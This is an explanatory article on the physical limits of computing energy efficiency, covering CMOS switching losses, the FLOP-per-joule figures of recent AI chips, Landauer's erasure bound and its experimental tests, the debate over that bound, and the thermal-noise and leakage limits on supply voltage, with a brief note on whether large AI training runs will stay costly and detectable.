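# Physical limits on the energy efficiency of computation, and whether large computations will stay costly and visible

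## Why computing uses energy, and how efficient chips are now

The energy efficiency of computation is the amount of computing a machine does per joule of energy. Practically all of that energy ends up as heat, because a processor does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. A chip that draws 700 watts therefore warms a room as much as a 700-watt heater. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that energy efficiency has improved roughly a quadrillion-fold (10^15) since ENIAC, an early electronic computer from 1946.

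That improvement cannot continue forever in current kinds of machines. Some limits follow from thermodynamics and apply to any machine that erases information. Others come from current chip designs, and different designs might avoid them. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and some proposals for governing AI rest on the assumption that computations of that size will keep needing a lot of hardware and electricity.

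### Switches, charge and heat

Nearly all present processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). They are built from transistors, which are switches without moving parts. In each transistor, a silicon channel runs between two contacts, and a thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third electrode above it, called the gate. In one type of transistor, a high voltage on the gate draws charge carriers into the channel so that it conducts, while the other type conducts when the gate voltage is low. "Complementary" refers to the pairing of these two types. In the simplest circuit, the inverter, one transistor can connect the output to the power supply and the other can connect it to ground. The same input controls both, so only one conducts in either steady state. A high input gives a low output, and vice versa. Larger circuits work on the same principle.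 An AND gate takes about six transistors, and a circuit that adds three bits takes about 28.

The output of such a circuit connects by a wire to the gates of other transistors. The wire and gates together act as a small capacitor, which holds charge in proportion to the voltage on it. The ratio of charge to voltage is the capacitance, C. An output charged to the supply voltage V represents a 1, and a discharged output represents a 0. Physically, then, a digital chip mostly charges and discharges billions of these capacitors.

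When an output rises from zero volts to V, a charge Q = CV flows out of the supply. The supply delivers all of this charge at the full voltage V, so it provides an energy of QV = CV². The capacitor's voltage climbs from zero to V as the charge arrives, averaging V/2, so the capacitor stores only ½CV². The other half becomes heat in the resistance of the transistor and the wire. When the output later falls back to zero, the partner transistor connects it to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. Each transition therefore dissipates ½CV², and a full cycle of charging and discharging dissipates CV².

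A better conductor would not reduce the loss. With lower resistance, the current is larger but flows for a shorter time, and it produces the same heat. This is because the supply holds a fixed voltage and the transistor connects it abruptly. The ½CV² loss is therefore a property of this type of circuit, not a law of nature. A circuit that raised its supply voltage gradually, keeping it only slightly above the capacitor's, would lose less, and reversible computing uses this method.

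On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, according to Ho and colleagues, so a wire one millimeter long has about 0.2 picofarads. At 0.65 volts, a plausible supply voltage for a modern chip, each transition on that wire turns about 42 femtojoules into heat (a femtojoule is 10^-15 J). Switching a single logic gate uses between 0.1 and 100 femtojoules, according to Ho and colleagues' survey of published figures. Conventional designers have two main ways to reduce the energy used per transition. They can lower the capacitance, which saves energy in proportion, or lower the voltage, which saves more because the energy depends on the voltage squared, so half the voltage produces a quarter of the heat. Some current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off, which uses energy even when nothing switches.

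### Operations per joule

AI computations consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in "floating-point" form. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual measure of efficiency for AI hardware is FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), the number of these operations a chip completes for each joule it turns into heat. A watt is a joule per second, so dividing the operations per second on a chip's specification sheet by its power in watts gives its FLOP/J.

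The American chip designer NVIDIA introduced the H100, a convenient reference point, in 2022. It performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA rates its power at up to 700 watts. That works out to about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or 0.7 picojoules (700 femtojoules) per operation.

The "16-bit" in that description refers to the number format, which sets how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and can distinguish up to 65,536 values, while FP8 can distinguish up to 256 and FP4 up to 16. Neural networks tolerate this coarseness surprisingly well, especially when scaling factors are added. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, attaches a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 16 numbers and a further factor to the whole array, so that the few available values fit the range of the data. NVIDIA reports accuracy often within about 1% of FP8.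 The shared factors raise storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

Computing with fewer bits uses less energy because the circuit performs fewer operations. Multiplying two numbers by the method taught in school means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A 4-bit integer multiplier needs 16 AND gates for these partial products, plus a dozen small adders, and Ho and colleagues put the total at about 300 transistors. Scaling that total with the square of the length gives about 4,800 for a 16-bit multiplier. Moving and storing a number also uses energy, but that energy grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

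FLOP/J figures for FP4 and FP16 measure different operations, and no fixed ratio converts one into the other. Halving the number of bits would quadruple efficiency if all the energy went to arithmetic, but only double it if all the energy went to moving data. Real chips show both ratios, depending on how much silicon their designers gave to each format. The H100 runs FP8 exactly twice as fast as FP16. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, runs FP8 four times as fast as FP16 (20.1 against 5 quadrillion operations per second) and FP4 twice as fast as FP8.

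Many headline figures on specification sheets are also misleading because they assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a prescribed pattern but the manufacturer counts them as done. The H100's advertised FP16 rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second is twice its rate without sparsity.

### Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

For about three decades, chips became more efficient almost as a by-product of becoming smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and its supply voltage by the same factor. For one generation of chips, that factor is roughly 0.7. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to about half, so each transition uses about a third as much energy. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch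 about 1.4 times as fast. Together, these changes leave the heat per square centimeter about the same, a result known as Dennard scaling.

Until around 2005, supply voltage fell as transistors shrank. Processors went from 5 volts in the early 1990s to roughly 1.2 volts, which alone cut the energy of a transition about 17-fold. Transistors kept shrinking after that, but voltage stopped falling in proportion, because a transistor designed for a much lower voltage leaks too much current when it is off. In the two decades since, the supply has fallen to perhaps 0.65 or 0.7 volts, which reduces the energy of a transition by a further factor of about three.

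The energy efficiency of whole computers has also improved more slowly since 2000. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, a pattern now known as Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD found that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to about 2.6 years. This reduces the improvement per decade from a factor of about 76 to about 14.

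### AI chips since the H100

By one estimate, AI chips have improved somewhat faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) fitted a trend to leading AI processors and found that their efficiency doubled every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 topic page, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly 40% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, implies a slower rate. It reports that leading chips do about ten times more computation per watt than those of a decade ago. That works out at 26% a year, while growth of 40% a year would have given a factor of 29. The AI Index takes much of its hardware data from Epoch AI, so the gap probably comes more from which chips and formats are compared than from any disagreement about the hardware.

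The manufacturers' specifications show how much the choice of format matters. The table divides each chip's peak dense rate by its maximum rated power.

| Chip | Rated power | FP16 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP8 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP4 (10^12 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
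| Microsoft Maia 200 (2026) | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

Two of the power ratings are uncertain. For Rubin, NVIDIA assumed 1,800 watts per chip in a June 2026 datasheet whose figures it calls preliminary, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported an increase to 2,300 watts, so the Rubin figures are given as ranges. For Maia 200, Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750 watts, but a comparison table in heise's *Microsoft Azure*, which is also the source for the chip's 16-bit rate, lists an estimated 880 watts. Using 880 watts would lower the Maia figures by about 15%.

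In the FP16 column, efficiency has improved very little. Rubin is between 1.2 and 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 after four years, a gain of 5 to 12% a year. It is hardly more efficient than MTIA, a chip that Meta designed for its own data centers, which Epoch AI listed at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 2024. Blackwell Ultra is less efficient than Blackwell in this format because NVIDIA raised the power and used the extra power for 4-bit arithmetic. In FP8, the gain from H100 to Rubin is 2.7- to 3.4-fold, or around 30% a year, which is close to the published trends. Comparing the H100's FP16 figure with Rubin's FP4 figure gives an improvement of up to 14-fold, mostly due to the change of format.

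The first column doesn't show that the technology has stalled, because NVIDIA has deliberately given its additional silicon to the short formats. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Rubin's dense FP4 and FP8 rates are about 3.5 times those of Blackwell, against 1.6 times for FP16, and calls the short formats NVIDIA's main route to higher performance. A chip built only for 16-bit work would presumably do better at it than Rubin does. Still, the pattern suggests that a good part of the recent progress came from using fewer bits, and there are few left to remove. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. It is far from clear that training would work after even one more halving.

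All these figures describe a chip running at its peak rate, which real programs do not reach, and they leave out the power used by everything around the chip. Epoch AI's *GPUs power usage in AI data centers* estimates that a site built from Blackwell systems draws 2.44 times the power of its AI chips. Processors, networking and storage inside the servers account for a factor of 1.53, equipment between the servers for 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses for 1.4. Counting the whole site reduces Blackwell's 2.1 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule to about 0.85 × 10^12. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips and 1.6 × 10^20 FP16 operations per second, or 1.6 × 10^12 per joule for the whole site. That figure looks optimistic because it allows 2,500 watts per chip for the entire facility, when the chip by itself may draw 2,300, and because the advertised total is the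 peak rate of one chip multiplied by 40,000.

Training a recent leading language model takes around 10^26 operations, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. At the H100's 16-bit efficiency, that requires 7 × 10^13 joules, or about 20 gigawatt-hours, even with every chip at its peak and no energy spent on cooling, and all of it has to leave the building as heat. Better chips have so far kept reducing the energy needed for a computation of a given size, but developers have responded with larger computations, and the power needed to train leading models has doubled every year. If efficiency stopped rising, for instance at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, about 200 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency, the energy needed for a given computation would stop falling. Ten times the computation would then take ten times the electricity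 and give off ten times the heat, which is relevant to whether outsiders could still detect a very large computing site.

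## Landauer's bound: the minimum heat from erasing a bit

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this minimum in 1961. No change of design can lower it, unlike the ½CV² loss of conventional circuits.

### From two states to one

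In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer pictured a one-bit memory as a particle that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to one chosen valley, say the right, whichever valley it started in.

If the operator knows where the particle is, this need not use any energy. A particle on the right can stay there. The operator can push a particle on the left over the hill and recover the energy by braking it on the way down. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally applies the same procedure to a bit whatever its value. Landauer showed that without friction no single push works for both starting positions. The laws of mechanics run equally well backward. If one push brought the particle to rest at the same point from either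 valley, the reversed push would have to send it from that point to two different places, which is impossible. With friction the task is easy, because the particle loses its excess energy and settles in the right valley from either side. The minimum heat follows from counting states:

1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either valley. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, so two possible valleys instead of one add k ln 2.
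2. After the erasure, the particle is certainly in the right valley, and the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

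At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Switching a logic gate now takes 0.1 to 100 femtojoules, which is between 35,000 and 35 million times the bound.

The same counting works for operations that lose a fractional number of bits. Landauer's example is a tiny machine with three bits. In each cycle it puts the AND of the first two bits in the third position and overwrites the first two with the third bit's old value. Eight equally likely starting states lead to only four final states, two with a probability of 3/8 and two with a probability of 1/8. The machine loses 1.19 bits of entropy per cycle and must give off at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer printed 1.18 kT, apparently because he calculated the entropy in bits and left out the factor ln 2.)

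### Logical and physical irreversibility

Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. AND is an example, since three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. NOT is logically reversible. Logical irreversibility differs from physical irreversibility, which means that a process raises the total entropy, so that nothing can afterward restore both the system and its surroundings.

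Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, explained in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003) that the two properties don't always go together. In his formulation, whenever two logical states merge into one, the entropy of everything that does not carry information must rise by at least as much as the entropy of the information falls. This applies to explicit erasure, and also when two branches of a program rejoin and the machine keeps no record of which one it took.

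Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but it can be physically reversible. The memory loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain k ln 2, so the total stays the same, as when a piston slowly compresses a gas at constant temperature. Erasure is wasteful when the bit's value was already fixed, because the bit had no entropy to lose and nothing offsets the surroundings' gain. This is usually the case in a computer, because a program's input determines its intermediate results.

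A machine can avoid this heat if it still holds information that determines the bit's value. For example, if it stores two identical copies of a number, it can clear one by subtracting the other. It can undo that step by adding the number back, so the step is logically reversible and the bound does not apply. Bennett argued that any deterministic program can be rearranged into reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input. Reversible computing builds on this idea.

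### Experimental tests

Nobody tested the bound directly for about fifty years, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat for a thermometer to measure. Physicists eventually did it by tracking a single particle and calculating the heat from its motion and the known forces on it. A group in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account.

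The experimenters used a glass bead two micrometers across, suspended in water, as the memory. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometer apart 10,000 times a second, so the spots acted on the bead like two steady energy valleys. At full laser power, the hill between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would cross it by chance only about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the hill was 2.2 kT high, moved the whole water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead toward the chosen valley, and then restored the hill. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting.

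The average heat fell as the erasures became slower. A fit to the data gave a limit of 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. Some single runs produced less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat. This is consistent with theory because the second law restricts only the average at this scale.

The test had weaknesses. The bead ended up in the wrong valley in at least 5% of runs, and an erasure that fails one time in 20 has a lower minimum heat, about 0.49 kT. The group dealt with this by averaging only the successful runs. It also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the hill, which it estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of the bound.

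Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) removed most of these problems in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers across and simulated a two-valley landscape with feedback. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located the particle, a computer calculated the force the landscape would exert at that point, and electrodes applied it. This let the experimenters choose any landscape, and they made the hill between the valleys 13 kT high, enough to prevent accidental crossings. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the limit of slow operation. In a control, they lowered and raised the hill in the same way but never tilted the landscape, so the particle ended in a random valley and the number of possible states stayed at two. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is perhaps the best part of the experiment because it links the energy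 used to merging the states rather than to handling the particle.

In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues got a similar result with a system closer to real memories. They switched nanomagnets, tiny magnets that can point in either of two directions, and measured about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules per operation at 300 K, roughly 45% above the bound. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* (2024) describes an experiment with a logically reversible operation, which erases nothing. The operation acted on a bit with an energy of 30 kT and turned only 0.01 kT into heat. A machine can therefore use a signal much stronger than the surrounding thermal noise without having to lose that energy.

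### Why speed costs extra

An erasure reaches kT ln 2 only if it is infinitely slow. Dragging a particle over a distance d in a time τ takes a force proportional to its speed, d/τ. The work done against friction is that force times d, so the extra heat grows as d²/τ. It comes to about kT × (d²/D)/τ, where D is the particle's diffusion constant, a measure of how fast it wanders by itself. The particle would take roughly d²/D to wander the distance d, so an erasure lasting that long releases about one extra kT, and an erasure ten times as fast releases about ten. Jun and colleagues measured 1.4 times this estimate. In the Lyon experiment the extra heat was 8.15 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so an erasure lasting five seconds produced about 2.3 kT in all.

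These particles were far larger and slower than the electrons in a transistor, and a smaller, more mobile carrier of information can come equally close to the bound at much higher speed. But Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that, even with a better procedure, erasing a bit in a finite time τ requires extra work proportional to 1/τ. Physicists are still studying the best procedures for other kinds of memory, such as oscillators with little friction, the subject of *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure of an underdamped memory* (2026).

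The hill can raise the heat far above the bound. In one of Landauer's models, it stays in place during switching, and the operator only tilts the valleys and waits for thermal motion to carry the particle across. A steeper tilt makes the crossing faster, but the particle then loses more energy on arrival. By Landauer's formula, a bit that lasts a week and switches in a nanosecond would dissipate about 70 kT per switch, a hundred times the bound. The bead experiments avoided most of this extra heat by lowering the hill first.

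### Why cooling does not lower the total

The bound is proportional to temperature, so a very cold memory can erase a bit with very little heat. In October 2026 news outlets reported a superconducting memory that came within about five times the bound at 4.2 K, where the bound is only 4 × 10^-23 joules. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) described the experiments, which used a thin film of niobium. A magnetic field can pass through such a film as a vortex, a narrow thread of field with current circling it. Irregularities in the film hold the vortex in place, and where two of these resting places lie a few nanometers apart, the vortex's position can represent a bit.

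The experimenters pushed single vortices back and forth with an alternating current, tracked them with a magnetic sensor on a fine tip, and calculated the work per cycle from the lag between the push and the movement. Under this steady alternating push, the vortex starts each crossing from a known position, whereas erasure has to work from either position, so they did not measure an erasure. The figure of five times the bound comes from a simulated erasure at 150,000 cycles per second, with parameters that match one of the measured pairs of resting places. At 250 million cycles per second, the highest speed the experimenters consider feasible, they expect the figure to be about ten times the bound.

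The vortex in that pair hopped between its two positions on its own about 7,000 times a second, so it would keep a bit for only a fraction of a millisecond. Pairs that held the vortex firmly took more work per cycle. The result shows that a tiny solid-state memory can work near the bound at useful speeds, but a memory that has to keep its data longer would need more energy.

The heat from a cold memory also has to reach the room, and this takes work. By Carnot's formula, a refrigerator that removes heat Q from a temperature T_cold and releases it at T_room needs work of at least

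W = Q × (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold.

With an ideal refrigerator, the room receives Q + W = Q × T_room / T_cold. If Q is the smallest possible, kT_cold ln 2, this total is kT_room ln 2, exactly the room-temperature bound. At 4.2 K, an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work for each joule it removes, and real refrigerators need several times more. Erasing a bit at five times the bound at 4.2 K therefore releases at least five times the 300 K bound into the room, or 1.4 × 10^-20 joules. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, mentions a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips and notes that refrigeration shrinks it considerably. The Carnot factor alone would reduce a million to about 14,000.

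The bound therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up. Naturally cold surroundings lower it, but not by much anywhere on Earth. At −40 °C it is 22% lower than at 300 K. Cooling a chip can also help in other ways, such as by reducing leakage, but it saves energy overall only if the gain exceeds the energy the refrigerator uses.

### Norton's objections

Most physicists accept the bound, but its derivation has persistent critics. The best known is John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. In *A Hot Mess*, he objects to assigning an entropy of k ln 2 to a bit before its erasure. He argues that the formula S = k ln W applies to a system that actually wanders among its W states, and a memory that did so would be useless. A stored bit sits in one valley, and the probability of one half reflects only what someone knows about it. In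 Norton's view, erasure just moves the particle, and nothing in the logic of the operation requires its entropy to fall. The k ln 2 comes from the usual procedure, which removes the hill, lets the particle wander through both valleys and then squeezes it back into one.

Bennett had already answered similar arguments from Norton, John Earman and Orly Shenker. He agrees that a bit in a computer usually has a definite value, and that entropy rises when the particle gains access to both valleys. His defense doesn't need the bit to be random, because it relies on the fact that the laws of motion never merge two complete physical states into one. A fixed procedure that takes either value of a bit to the same final value must therefore move the difference into other parts of the machine or its surroundings. This generalizes Landauer's argument about the reversed push, and it seems to be enough for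 ordinary computers, which do apply fixed procedures to bits of either value. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also treats the bound as a rigorous consequence of statistical physics. The bead experiments can't settle the dispute, because they all used the procedure Norton criticizes, in which the hill is lowered.

Norton also argues that kT ln 2 is too low to attain. At the scale of molecules, a process that creates no entropy is as likely to run backward as forward. For the odds of completion to be 20 to 1, the process must create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, which is more than four times the k ln 2 in Landauer's bound. Norton applies this to every step of a computation, including steps that erase nothing. If he is right, reversible computers must also release a minimum amount of heat per step.

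Bennett's models avoid this because they don't have to complete each step reliably. His machines drift back and forth at random, and a very weak push is enough for slow progress on average, so the heat released per step approaches zero as the machine slows down. The measured loss of 0.01 kT supports Bennett, but not conclusively, because measurements on single bits generally leave out the equipment that drives them, and the entropy Norton describes could arise there. But one driving mechanism can serve many bits at once, so the heat per bit could presumably still be small.

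Part of this debate concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to gain useful work in violation of the second law. The standard solution is that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, which turns at least as much work into heat as the demon gained. Earman and Norton objected that this solution is circular because it assumes the second law in order to defend it. Bennett concedes that they have a point and defends Landauer's principle mainly as an explanation of which step produces the heat. That explanation is also disputed, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the heat to measurement. Even if the argument is circular, the bound still limits computers and is as firm as the second law. The dispute over which step produces the heat matters more, because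 if measuring or copying a bit always produced heat, a computer could not avoid heat by never erasing anything.

### How many erasures an operation needs

The bound sets the minimum heat per erased bit, so the energy a calculation needs also depends on how many bits it erases. A multiplication that takes in two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit result discards about 16 bits. A conventional multiplier discards far more, because its thousands of transistors form logic gates that overwrite their previous outputs. Converting the bound into FLOP/J therefore requires assuming a number of erasures per operation, which depends on the circuit's design.

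The minimum energy cost of a computing step may be zero. In 1961 Landauer thought that useful computers had to erase bits. He argued that a machine that kept every intermediate result would run out of memory, and that preparing enough blank memory in advance would itself be a form of erasure. In *Information is Physical* (1991), he took the opposite view, that a computer has no unavoidable energy cost per step.

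## Thermal noise, leakage and the lowest workable voltage

Landauer's bound sets the minimum heat from erasing a bit, but it does not cover the energy a circuit needs to hold a bit steady. At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons move at random, so the voltage on every wire and gate fluctuates. Occasionally a fluctuation is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. A signal needs enough energy to make such errors very rare, and a conventional circuit later turns that energy into heat.

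### The energy that keeps errors rare

The probability that thermal motion supplies an extra energy E at a given moment falls roughly as exp(−E/kT), so it drops tenfold with every additional 2.3 kT. If E is the energy needed to push a switch into the wrong state, exp(−E/kT) is roughly the chance of an error each time the switch operates.

A large chip has about 10^11 transistors. At 10^9 cycles per second, they have about 3 × 10^27 chances to fail in a year. Keeping the expected number of errors below one requires an error probability, exp(−E/kT), smaller than 1 in 3 × 10^27, so E must be at least kT × ln(3 × 10^27), or about 63 kT. At 300 K this is 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, roughly 90 times the Landauer bound. Even the most efficient logic gates today use almost 400 times as much, about 0.1 femtojoules.

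Because of the logarithm, the result depends only weakly on the assumptions. A site with 100,000 such chips would need about 12 kT more per switch to keep the total number of errors the same. Even a chip that made one error every second would need 46 kT. Ho and colleagues collected published estimates of the minimum, which run from 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules per switch, or about 7 to 145 kT. At the low end, a switch would fail about once in 1,400 operations, which is workable only with a great deal of error correction.

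The simple model gives each transistor one chance to fail per cycle, although most transistors are idle in any given cycle, many wrong values disappear before a circuit stores them, and noise can fluctuate more than once within a cycle. Miscounting these chances by a factor of 100 would change E by only about 5 kT. A more important problem is that E is not simply the energy stored on a gate. The model also leaves out disturbances that aren't thermal, such as interference between neighboring wires, dips in the supply voltage and stray particles from cosmic rays.

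Error correction could reduce E, but not by much. A processor that tolerated one error in 10^10 operations would need 23 kT per switch instead of 63, a reduction of at most 2.7 times. The simplest form of correction, which runs three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote, uses more energy than it saves. The vote is wrong only if two copies fail together, so each copy needs only about 32 kT per switch, but the three together need 97 kT even before counting the voting circuit. Checking a large block of results at once and repeating the work after a failure should use less energy. In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* (2016), Agarwal, Cook and colleagues looked for the best balance between smaller signals and more correction, and found methods with an energy limit about half that of existing ones.

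### Models that follow single electrons

Engineers usually model noise by adding a random voltage with a bell-shaped distribution to an otherwise predictable circuit. This works for typical fluctuations, but *Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics* (2022) points out that it fails for the rare, large ones that cause errors. Newer models, based on the framework in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* (2020), instead treat the current through a transistor as single electrons jumping in both directions at random times. The heat released by a jump fixes the ratio between its forward and backward rates, which keeps the model consistent with the second law of thermodynamics.

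*Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito, 2021) applies this method to the standard memory cell inside processors, in which two inverters form a loop and each holds the other's input steady. To cause an error, a thermal fluctuation only has to push the two voltages to their midpoint, because the circuit may then flip by itself. For ideal transistors and a fairly high supply voltage V, the error rate falls roughly as exp(−CV²/6kT), where C is the capacitance at each inverter's output. The exponent is a third of the stored energy, ½CV², divided by kT, so each output would have to store around 200 kT rather than 63 kT for the same protection as in the example above.

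The smallest modern transistors have a capacitance of about 50 attofarads (50 × 10^-18 farads). With that value, the full formula gives an exponent of 63 at about 0.19 volts. At 0.7 volts the exponent is close to 1,000, so a thermal error would almost never happen. Thermal errors therefore can't be the reason chips still run at 0.7 volts.

A designer could also keep the voltage low and link several cells so that they stabilize one another. In *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) simulated chains of up to seven cells at total supply voltages of about 57 to 72 millivolts. Longer chains held their stored bit for longer, but with diminishing returns, apparently because a flip in one part of the chain spreads easily to the rest. Raising the voltage gave the same stability with less heat, so here too redundancy takes more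 energy than a stronger signal.

These models have some experimental support. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, measured the noise in pairs of inverters at about 140 millivolts. They work at Extropic, an American company that wants to use such noise for computing, and TSMC made the chip with an advanced production process. The model reproduced the main features of the fluctuations. Thermal noise made up about 70% of the signal power, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to defects that trap and release charge. However, the experiment tested everyday fluctuations around a steady voltage, not the rare flips between states. The predicted error rates at higher voltages are still extrapolations, and they leave out charge traps and the quantum effects that become important in transistors smaller than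 about 10 nanometers.

### Sixty millivolts per decade

A more immediate obstacle to low voltage is that transistors do not turn off sharply. In an off transistor, the channel forms an energy barrier, and a few electrons in the adjoining contact have enough thermal energy to cross it. Their number falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by kT, just as the error rate does. The gate controls the current by raising and lowering this barrier, but a change of one millivolt on the gate can change the barrier by at most one millivolt times the charge of an electron, q. Reducing the current tenfold therefore takes a change in gate voltage of at least

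(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 mV at 300 K.

The thermal voltage, kT/q, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The subthreshold swing is the change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold, stated in millivolts per decade. Real transistors have a somewhat larger swing than the ideal because the silicon under the channel weakens the gate's control. The swing also grows with temperature, and at 100 °C the ideal value is 74 millivolts. Better manufacturing can bring an ordinary transistor close to the ideal value but not below it.

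A designer who wants to lower the supply voltage by 100 millivolts must therefore choose between lower speed and higher leakage, a trade-off that ended Dennard scaling. If the transistor's threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on properly, stays the same, the transistor carries less current when on. It then charges the next gate more slowly, and the chip has to run at a lower speed. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts as well preserves most of the speed but increases leakage about 46-fold, even with the ideal swing.

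How much power a chip loses to leakage depends heavily on the design of its transistors and their threshold voltage. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes at 0.65 volts, the chip would lose 520 watts, most of its rated power. FinFETs, transistors with a gate that wraps around three sides of the channel, can leak as little as 2 × 10^-13 amperes, which would reduce the total to about 0.01 watts. But if leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold is lowered, lowering it by 280 millivolts would bring back the full 520 watts. Ho and colleagues treat leakage as negligible in their estimate of the best possible chip, provided the supply voltage is high enough. They also cite an argument that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

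### From 36 millivolts to 0.7 volts

A lower limit on the supply comes from the need to restore signals. Each logic gate receives a slightly degraded voltage and has to pass on a cleaner one, so a small change at its input must produce a larger change at its output. In other words, its gain has to exceed 1. The engineers Richard Swanson and James Meindl worked out in 1972 when an inverter meets this condition. At very low voltage, its gain at the midpoint between 0 and 1 is (exp(V/(2kT/q)) − 1)/n, where n is the transistor's swing divided by the ideal swing. Setting the gain to 1 gives

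V_min = 2 (kT/q) × ln(1 + n).

For an ideal transistor, n is 1 and the minimum is 36 millivolts at 300 K. *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) applied the formula to transistors with a swing of 90 millivolts per decade and got 48 millivolts. A simulated chain of inverters worked at that voltage, although its signals spanned less than 30 millivolts.

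Meindl and Davis (2000), in *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, connected this minimum to Landauer's number. A capacitor charged with a single electron at 36 millivolts stores an energy of ½qV, which is exactly kT ln 2. They derived the same value for a wire treated as a noisy communication channel. A real signal would need more energy, because at kT ln 2 the rule exp(−E/kT) gives an error probability of one half.

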